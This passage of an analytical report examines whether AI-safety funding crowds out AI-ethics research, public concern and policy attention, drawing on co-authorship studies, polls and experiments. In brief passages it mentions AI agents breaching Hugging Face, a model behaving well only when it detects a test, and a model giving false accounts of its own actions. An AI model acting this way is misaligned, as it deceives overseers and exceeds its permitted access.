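Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these activities reinforce one another and join several overlapping groups into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. A prize competition, for instance, can show newcomers which problems matter and give the winners a reputation that helps with their next application. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, and so continue to spread the community's ideas outside it. *Epistemic Norms* adds that the study found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation,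 with a risk that everyone will think alike.

Ahmed also said that she and some colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism. If that is common, public records understate how much research the movement's donors pay for. She argued that with fuller disclosure, people would start to see how some voices "are crowding out others".

The study can't show that, because it deliberately leaves out the AI ethics community and explains how people join AI safety without examining what they would have done instead. It appeared in a special issue edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who had looked for papers about power that were having trouble getting published. Gebru and Torres's article on TESCREAL was in the same issue. Contributors helped review one another's work. This process may have improved the papers, but a skeptic of the whole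 project would have reviewed them more critically.

Metcalf described the recruitment as a "funnel" that pulls scientists and policy specialists into one ideology. In the same conversation, he said that most work on AI is already practical and grounded but lacks money, attention and coherence, and he didn't mention a shortage of people.

UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk in which Ahmed would present early findings from interviews with members of the community. This later project could fill part of the gap if the interviews cover what members were planning to do before they found AI safety.

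### Counting people and papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the most useful count of people in AI safety. It lists the organizations in the field and estimates the full-time-equivalent staff at each. The total is about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its author's estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 100 did non-technical work.

Some of that growth probably comes from better counting. Non-technical staff grew by roughly 30% a year, according to the analysis. At that rate, a total of 500 people in 2025 would have been about 230 in 2022, more than double the earlier estimate. A list of organizations can also leave out people who work alone or in ordinary university departments.

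There seems to be no similar head count for AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that scholars have begun to map the AI safety community but not the AI ethics community. Their own study compares 1,770 papers on ethics with 1,780 on safety. The ethics papers are everything the two main AI ethics conferences published from 2018 to July 2025, apart from talks and workshop proposals. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organizations and a number of individual researchers. The two totals are nearly equal because of how the papers were collected, so they are weak evidence of the fields' relative size.

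Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used the same conferences for both fields. They found 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 authors. The number of papers per year rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 figure of 1,275 leaves out two of the largest conferences, whose proceedings were not yet available.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
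|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

These figures don't show two groups of equal size. There are about sixteen times as many safety authors (9,634) as technical staff in the organizational count (600). Many of these authors wrote only one paper in six years, and "safety" here includes a lot of ordinary engineering research, such as work on models that fail when their data change. Most of these authors have probably never had a grant from a catastrophic-risk funder.

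### How separate the two communities are

*Mind the Gap!* began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or security. Roytburg and Miller wrote a list of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "interpretability", and another of 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". About 11,800 papers contained at least one term. They then used a language model to check the titles and abstracts of these papers and discard those that weren't mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

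Each remaining paper's score was the number of safety terms it contained divided by the total number of matching terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75 and count as mixed. Only papers that scored exactly 1 counted as pure safety, and only those that scored exactly 0 counted as pure ethics. Each author's score was calculated the same way from all their papers combined.

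Roytburg and Miller checked the first step on 225 papers they had labeled by hand. The keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the rates of false matches were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore added the language model, which agreed with two human readers more than 90% of the time about which papers to keep. But the safety and ethics scores still depend on the keywords. "Misinformation" and "copyright" are ethics terms and "validation" is a safety term, so a stray word in an abstract could change a paper's label.

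The main analysis covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and links any two who have written together. Of these links, 83.1% join people from the same community. The share is 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. Researchers have a fairly strong preference for co-authors from their own community. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the overall share would be about 51%, judging by the number of links each group has.

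The separation between the two groups is probably weaker than 83.1% suggests. The three percentages match to the decimal a calculation with only two groups, yet half of these authors had mixed scores. The calculation must either have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Leaving them out removes the people most likely to work across the divide. Assigning them to a side treats a paper by two people with mixed interests as evidence of separation.

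Roytburg and Miller next examined how much contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between the two groups, then repeated the test after shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
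| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

One percent of the authors is about 46 people, so contact between the communities runs through a small group. But the share of contact that runs through this group is almost as high when the community labels are random. Prolific researchers connect everyone in this network, including people within the same field, and their importance has little to do with the dispute between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within one community rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

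The distances between the two communities are smaller than the paper's word "schism" suggests. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs. By that measure, a typical ethics researcher is slightly closer to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers. Within seven steps, the difference between same-community and cross-community pairs is no longer statistically significant.

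Roytburg and Miller conclude that entrenched institutions, including separate conferences, departments and funding streams, keep the safety and ethics communities apart, but their data don't cover funding. They also don't compare the two fields with another pair of specialties, such as computer vision and speech recognition, where researchers presumably also write mostly with colleagues who know the subject.

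### What would show that AI ethics lost people

The separation that Roytburg and Miller found between the ethics and safety networks would also appear if the two communities had always recruited from different places and never lost anyone to each other. If many researchers had moved from ethics to safety, the network would look less divided, because those researchers would have co-authors on both sides. The separation is therefore weak evidence against a mass departure of established ethics researchers. It is not evidence about students who chose safety before publishing anything, the group most recruitment programs target.

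Career histories would be much better evidence. The *Mind the Gap!* data could be a start, since they include each author's papers by year. Someone could count the authors who wrote about ethics in 2021 and about safety in 2024, and those who moved the other way, then check who paid for the work.

Fellowship applications could show what the students would otherwise have done. MATS turns away most of its applicants, and those who narrowly miss a place are probably similar to those who narrowly get one. Suppose 10 of every 100 narrowly rejected applicants were working on present harms two years later, compared with 2 of every 100 who were narrowly admitted. The program would then have drawn about eight people away from present-harms work for every 100 places, a displacement rate of 0.08. If the rejected applicants had mostly gone into finance or ordinary software jobs, the rate would be close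 to zero. The comparison would miss some displacement, because rejected applicants can enter AI safety through another program.

The same rate does less damage with people than with money, because the two communities are closer in size. Applied to the 2026 rise in Coefficient's AI giving, a rate of 0.08 would cost present-harms groups about half of Humanity AI's yearly average. AI safety organizations have added about 700 staff since 2022, by the two estimates, so the same rate would mean 56 fewer people in present-harms work. That is equal to about 6% of the 1,003 authors who have published at least two papers on ethics alone. The percentage is rough, since authors aren't full-time staff and many people in AI ethics don't publish at conferences. Losing 56 people could still do serious damage if they were the ones with the technical skill to test a company's claims.

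### Who decides what counts as AI safety

Funding can also change what researchers study, even if they stay in the same jobs. A simple definition of AI safety would cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under that definition, a test for racial bias in hiring software would be AI safety research, and its developers could reasonably apply for AI safety funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers and organizations in the field don't use the term that way.

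Funders have power over this boundary. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most groups depend on donors worried about advanced AI, above all Coefficient. Grantees and grantmakers also know one another well. For example, METR, the evaluation nonprofit, has hired former Coefficient and Longview staff.

Critics inside the field use mechanistic interpretability as their example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language researchers complain that newcomers to the subject ignore the main academic conferences and rediscover existing methods. If Hendrycks is right, funders are influencing AI safety research, but mostly by shifting it from one technical subject to another.

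The field's history makes it hard to say whether the donors or the ideas came first. Campos and Schiff trace many of its concepts to two small organizations founded in the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers there wrote most of the early influential work, when only a few private donors supported the subject. Later, much richer donors may have chosen the field because they already accepted its questions. Their money then allowed hundreds more people to work on those questions.

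Published research is more varied than the funders' interests. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, the most common safety topic is badly specified systems, a topic that includes poor modeling choices and flawed benchmarks. Fewer papers cover weapons, cyberattacks and other catastrophic uses. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a field that began with alignment and, after criticism, expanded to include governance and the safety of whole systems.

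Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the two fields' titles and abstracts were from year to year. The fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble the average ethics paper. One would expect the reverse if safety money were pulling ethics research toward its own questions. But the fields would also have converged in this way if ethics researchers had moved to safety organizations and kept their old interests, or if authors in both fields had used the same AI tools to write their abstracts. The study has no data on funding, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of donors among the questions they leave open.

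Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have given the best-known account of what it is like to depend on a few donors. At the end of 2021 they published a paper that criticized their own field, the study of existential risk, for lacking a rigorous method. More than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the published text was the 28th version. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish and whether donors might stop funding them and their institutions.

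According to Cremer, senior scholars privately warned her and her co-author that criticizing central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from organizations such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," she added. She said that some reviewers told them the community was already intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism, and that these same people had tried to stop the paper. Others thanked her privately and asked not to be named.

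William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied publicly within the community. He said it pained him that they had worried about funding, and he offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, or to pass proposals to other potential funders. The offer was generous, but critics would still have to ask the movement they were criticizing for money, which was the difficulty Cremer had described.

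Cremer's account doesn't identify a grant that anyone lost, and researchers may stay afraid after any good reason for fear has gone. Still, if they expect criticism to lose them funding, some will avoid it even when no funder has threatened anything. They would probably first drop questions about the funders' own assumptions, including whether preventing extinction deserves priority over reducing present harms. Cremer wanted the movement to break up its large funding bodies and rely less on technology billionaires.

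### Research that serves both communities

Some research helps with both existential risk and present harms, whoever funds it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that researchers in both fields work on unreliable benchmarks, deliberate misuse, explaining models' decisions, and teaching AI systems what people value. Bristow and colleagues add that both communities support many of the same policies and don't trust companies to take these problems seriously.

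Audits are a good candidate for shared work. Ethics researchers have developed methods for checking deployed systems for bias, and safety researchers check models for dangerous abilities before release. Both need access to the system and protection from companies that don't welcome the results. A law that gave outside auditors such access could help both, even if they ran completely different tests.

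Incident reporting is similar. A public register could record both the false face match that put Williams in a Detroit jail and the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, making patterns easier to see. The useful details would differ, though. A lawyer for someone like Williams would want to know how often the software misidentifies Black men and what else the police had checked. An engineer studying the breach would want the agents' instructions and a log of their actions.

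Interpretability is the clearest example of a method that ethics and safety researchers share. One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature matches something a person would recognize, such as a city or an angry tone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics researchers use autoencoders to study bias, and that safety researchers use them to identify the concepts a model has learned.

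Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applicants, and an auditor suspects that it marks women down. The auditor could look for a feature that becomes active when an application mentions a women's college, suppress it, and see whether the ranking changes. A safety researcher could search the same model for a feature that becomes active when the model gives a false account of its own actions. Funding that improves the tools for finding such features helps both of them.

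But the auditor can test for bias more easily by sending the model pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. This would show whether the model treats women worse, without any access to its internal workings, because such discrimination appears in its ordinary answers. The safety researcher needs to look inside much more, because a model that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass any number of these checks. A donor who spends $10 million on autoencoders is therefore likely to do more for AI safety than for AI ethics, even though both can use the results.

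The rejected applicant also needs a reason she can understand, someone to appeal to, and a rule that makes the employer fix the software. Ethics researchers study these problems far more than safety researchers do, often together with the people affected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost no collaboration of this kind in safety research. If the model ranks men and women fairly but the employer also uses it to monitor every worker's messages, understanding its features better won't help the workers.

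## Public concern and extinction warnings

Critics such as Whittaker fear that people who keep hearing about extinction will pay less attention to surveillance or biased software. Others often reply that the warnings can't have changed many minds, because most people worry more about present harms anyway. Even if polls confirm that most people do, concern about present harms might have been higher still without the warnings.

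### How the question changes the ranking

Whether people rank present harms above extinction depends on what pollsters ask them to rate. YouGov, a polling company, asked 2,177 US citizens in February and March 2026 how concerned they were about technology's effects, from misinformation to the end of the human race. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 US adults that covered both extinction and the respondent's own job. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute, asked 2,140 adults in September 2026 how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

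In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report a June 2024 experiment in which 4,800 US adults rated existential and immediate risks on the same ten-point scales. Participants separately rated how likely each risk was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred.

| Type of question | Source | Extinction or loss of control | Present harms and job losses |
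|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about technology's effects | YouGov | 41% | Misinformation 84%, privacy 83%, government surveillance 76% |
| Concern about AI's effects | MarketingProfs | 36% | Losing one's own job or working hours: at most 28% |
| Importance for government policy | Labow | Keeping AI under human control: about 80% | Protecting workers: about 80% |
| Likelihood within ten years | Hoes and Gilardi | Lower | Higher |
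| Impact if it happened | Hoes and Gilardi | About equal | About equal |

People rank present harms higher when they judge how likely a harm is or how concerned they are about technology's effects on society, but they see little difference in severity. In the 2024 survey, more people were concerned about the end of the human race than about their own jobs.

Many people expect AI to damage the economy but don't expect it to hurt them. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2025 survey of 1,128 US citizens, 62% thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about their current job. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, describes the same pattern across North America and Europe in its review of polls, *What does the public think about AI*.

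Most of these job losses also lie in the future. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also quotes him as saying that in *The Terminator* robots "came back and killed everybody". Both of his worries are about the future. Polls that treat job losses as a present harm therefore make the public look more focused on the present than it is.

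Discrimination, the original subject of AI ethics, worries some groups much less than privacy or misinformation does. In early 2026, 70% of Democrats but only 44% of Republicans told YouGov that they were concerned about technology's effect on discrimination. Nearly as many Republicans, 37%, were concerned about technology ending the human race. In Britain, NatCen (2025), working with researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also found a link between people's political orientation and their views of AI's benefits and drawbacks.

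The early 2026 survey asked whether "a technology" might end the human race, so some respondents may have had nuclear weapons in mind, and some of those concerned about misinformation may have been thinking of social media. The results are therefore not strictly a ranking of AI's harms.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who sees a 1% chance that AI will end humanity might answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be terrible, or "not very concerned" because it is unlikely. Questions about likelihood avoid this problem, but the answers depend heavily on the format. In 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But when YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, only 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. These results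 are compatible, since someone who thinks AI might end humanity could still consider three other causes more likely.

### Opinion after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, a large part of the public learned how likely some AI researchers think human extinction is. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

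No donor had to pay for this publicity, since Coxon and Hubinger were speaking about their own employer. Philanthropy may have contributed indirectly by funding the earlier research and campaigns that made such estimates familiar to people in the field.

Polls from the following weeks show a lot of concern about extinction. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) probably takes its figure from the Politico poll that Landymore (2026) describes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. By the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

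Earlier figures were much lower. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% gave one of the top two answers. YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults in November, about six months after the extinction statement, and 43% did so. A late 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs used nearly the same wording and found 36%. So the best-known warning of 2023 was not followed by a lasting rise in concern.

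Different wording probably explains some of the rise from 36% to 73% in two years, because it is easier to agree that future systems "could potentially threaten" survival than that AI will end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Coxon's post can explain at most the last part of that three-year rise among liberals.

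People who worry a lot about one of AI's dangers seem to worry about the others too. There is little sign that liberals have become less concerned about AI's other effects, as they should have if people had a fixed amount of worry about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and Ortutay and Sanders report that Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to want the government to limit AI's environmental harm. In another September poll, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

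The evidence on change over time is thinner. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March, which suggests that ordinary worries didn't change much after the warnings. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. The "humans" option covers both a scammer with a cloned voice and a terrorist with a designed virus, so the question doesn't separate present harms from catastrophe. A proper test would repeat one list of specific harms, with identical wording, before and after September, which the published polls don't do.

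### Why attention might run short

The idea that problems compete for limited attention is much older than the argument about AI. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave the classic account in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), which describes newspapers, legislatures, courts and foundations as arenas where problems compete, each with a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has only so many pages, and a committee can hold only so many hearings. People also have limited time and sympathy for problems beyond their own lives.

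In this model, AI competes with crime and inflation for a place on the front page, and different accounts of what is wrong with AI compete to define the subject. Talk of extinction could therefore hurt or help present-harms groups. If newspapers gave AI a fixed number of stories, each story about extinction would replace one about another AI issue. If the warnings instead led editors to cover AI more and crime less, the number of stories about surveillance could hold steady or even increase.

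Hilgartner and Bosk thought that dramatic and novel problems tend to win public attention. Extinction and wrongful arrests are both dramatic, but wrongful arrests become less novel to editors as cases repeat. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which makes the subject easy to talk about, but warned that this "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

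The communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu tested a strict version of the theory in 1992, in which an issue can gain public attention only if others lose it. He followed news coverage and opinion polls on the Gulf War, the US budget deficit and the recession, and found that these issues did take attention from one another. Some of this was unavoidable, though, because the polls asked each person to name the single most important problem facing the country, so the share naming one issue could rise only if the share naming others fell.

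Later studies complicated this result. In 1995 Hans-Bernd Brosius and Hans Mathias Kepplinger distinguished "killer" issues on German television, which pushed others off the public agenda, from "victim" issues, which were displaced. Because issues differ in this way, evidence that one subject generally displaces another is weak evidence about a particular pair, such as extinction and bias.

Psychologists have a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", which Elke Weber used to explain why people who become more worried about one danger may worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test because it suddenly gave almost everyone a new worry. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people before and during the pandemic, and reported in 2021 that their concern about climate change had declined little, if at all. In 2023 Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber,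 distinguished worry from attention. They found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic, but those who worried more about the virus did not worry less about the climate.

The same could happen with AI. People might stay just as worried about surveillance but read and talk about it less. A survey that measured only worry would not detect that decline.

### Three experiments with headlines

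Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether extinction warnings reduce worry about present harms. Study 1, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. Study 2, that May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, included the 4,800 Americans mentioned above. Participants came from Prolific, a research recruitment website, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology. Nobody took part in more than one study.

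In each study, three groups of participants saw five headlines with short opening texts, and a control group saw none. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the answers.

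Participants then rated statements about AI. In Study 1, they rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this "capability" question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about the two separately in Study 2. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

The table shows the estimated effect of reading the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, a few results will look significant by chance. The p-values below are corrected for this. Values under 0.05 are usually considered significant.

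| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
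| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. Six of the seven estimates of their effect on ratings of immediate harm are also positive, although only the one from Study 1 is statistically significant after the correction. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings should have fallen.

 

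In that study, the extinction headlines raised the rating for immediate harm about two thirds as much as they raised the rating for existential harm. Warnings about one danger may make AI seem more dangerous in general.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, which is what the critics would predict. The result did not recur in Study 3. A rough calculation from that study's published figures suggests that any true drop there was probably smaller than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

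The gap between the two estimates is larger than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated every statement. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. The two estimates average to a drop of about 0.15 points, which is too small to support much of a complaint even if it is real.

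The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage. By February 2024, participants had already lived through the pause letter, the extinction statement and a year of stories about both. If those had reduced concern about bias, they would have done so in the control group too, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the reduction.

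In addition, the control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines didn't replace anything. On a real front page, a story about extinction might replace one about a wrongful arrest, and readers would never learn of the arrest. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms would come closer to that situation.

Participants can rate both dangers an 8 and still donate only to a group that works on extinction, because ratings don't force them to choose. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The data don't support a much stronger claim.

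According to the review of evidence in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), editors and officials may behave differently from survey respondents because they have a fixed number of pages or hearings to fill. The paper treats the experiments as a reason to doubt that individuals are distracted, but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

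### Searches and news stories

The December 2023 blog post that Swoboda and colleagues relied on provides early evidence on attention. It used Google search data from January 2022 onward to estimate whether interest in existential risk reduced interest in 14 topics, people and organizations connected with AI ethics or present harms.

Because a new chatbot can make people search for everything to do with AI, the model allows for general interest in the subject. In simplified form, it is:

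*interest in a topic* = *b* × *interest in existential risk* + *c* × *general interest in AI* + *other influences*

The number *b* is the effect of searches about existential risk on searches about the topic, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches normally vary. For copyright, *b* was −0.3 (95% interval −0.44 to −0.10), so a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright. For the Algorithmic Justice League, *b* was +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49), and for Emily Bender it was +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59).

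The estimated effect for the term "AI ethics" was small and negative, at −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02). The other ten effects, including the one for algorithmic bias, were indistinguishable from zero. Total searches for copyright and for AI ethics both rose after the spring of 2023, so if existential risk drew some interest away from them, other influences more than offset the loss.

These estimates are causal only if nothing outside the model affects both kinds of search, an assumption the writer admitted was unrealistic. A lawsuit over AI training data might prompt searches for "copyright" in a week when few people were discussing extinction. Searches for "copyright" also cover music, films and much else unrelated to AI.

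A plausible explanation for the positive result for Bender is that reporters who wrote about extinction often quoted critics, and readers then looked those critics up. The post found a similar pattern on Twitter, where Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all suddenly gained followers around the time of the extinction debate. This explanation doesn't help either side much, because the debate made these critics better known, but a reader who searches for Bender may learn only about her quarrel with AI safety, not about data workers.

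In a newer study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news about AI that newspapers and broadcasters published from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that reported negative effects and to sort those effects into categories. They found 16,312 such articles from 27 countries. An article could count in more than one category.

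| Subject | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Economic risks, including job losses | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Discrimination appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk. Even in Europe, where existential risk was especially prominent, only 9.0% of articles mentioned it. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). These figures make it hard to argue that extinction dominated coverage of AI's dangers in those years, although it may have done so in particular weeks or on front pages. The study counts a passing mention the same as a lead story.

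Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 42,853 of 163,314 articles, largely because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented. The researchers also checked 1,060 summaries by hand and judged that GPT-4o had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category.

More importantly, the published shares combine almost three years of news, so they can't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer when the extinction statement appeared, or whether there would have been more without it. Coxon's resignation would be a better test. It was sudden and had nothing to do with bias or surveillance, so a researcher could count stories on those subjects in the same outlets during the weeks before and after. A fall in the number of stories would be good evidence of displacement, but a fall only in their share might just mean that outlets had added stories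 about extinction.

### Donors who pay for journalism

Donors can influence coverage more directly by paying for it. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027. Its new fund will make grants to newsrooms and other AI reporting projects in mainstream and independent media. If a reporter costs $150,000 a year, $10 million would pay for about 67 years of one reporter's work, which could matter a great deal on a specialized subject.

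Donors focused on present AI harms also pay for journalism. MacArthur's technology program supports reporting on AI, and Humanity AI's members could fund more of it. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published an article criticizing AI safety's insularity. A grant from a catastrophic-risk funder therefore doesn't always produce favorable coverage, but one article is not enough to tell how such grants affect a publication's choice of subjects.

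There seems to be no published study of how these grants affect coverage. The effect depends largely on how a newsroom uses the money. If it hires an extra reporter, it can cover AI without cutting other coverage, and the reporter may well write about scams or layoffs. If it uses the grant to pay its court reporter to cover AI instead, the court beat may lose the person most likely to hear about a false facial recognition match. An article about AI safety would then have displaced one about a present AI harm, even though the paper was publishing more about AI.

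Tarbell could make the effect measurable by choosing at random among equally strong applicants. Researchers could then compare what the funded and unfunded newsrooms published over the following year, counting stories about extinction, present AI harms and other topics.

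## Lawmakers' time and the content of AI policy

Lawmakers' time is the hardest to increase of all the resources the two communities might compete for. Moskovitz can give more money in a good year, but the US Senate can't add weeks to its calendar just because more people want a bill passed. Expertise is also scarce, since few congressional offices employ anyone who knows much about AI.

Bills are easy to introduce. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at "mitigating harms". Very few will get a vote. If a committee has time to finish only one AI bill before an election and picks one on catastrophic risks, a bill on biased hiring software has to wait for the next Congress, where its sponsors must start again. In that case, the displacement rate would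 be 1, measured in bills instead of dollars.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, raised a similar concern in 2023. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he described a sense that "we get one shot" before Congress stops paying attention to a technology.

But one law can deal with both kinds of risk, and a bill pushed off the agenda may never have had the votes to pass. Anyone who blames catastrophic-risk donors for the lack of a law on present harms has to show that lawmakers would otherwise have passed one, and rule out more ordinary obstacles, such as company lobbying or a hostile president.

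### Fellows and think tanks

In that October 2023 report, Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create in 2022, ran the program, and nearly $3 million went to the first group of fellows. Senator Heinrich's adviser was a Horizon fellow. Others worked for Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the two Republicans among the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI, and for Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a license to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) also noted.

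Think tanks received far more. RAND got $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million in two grants since 2019.

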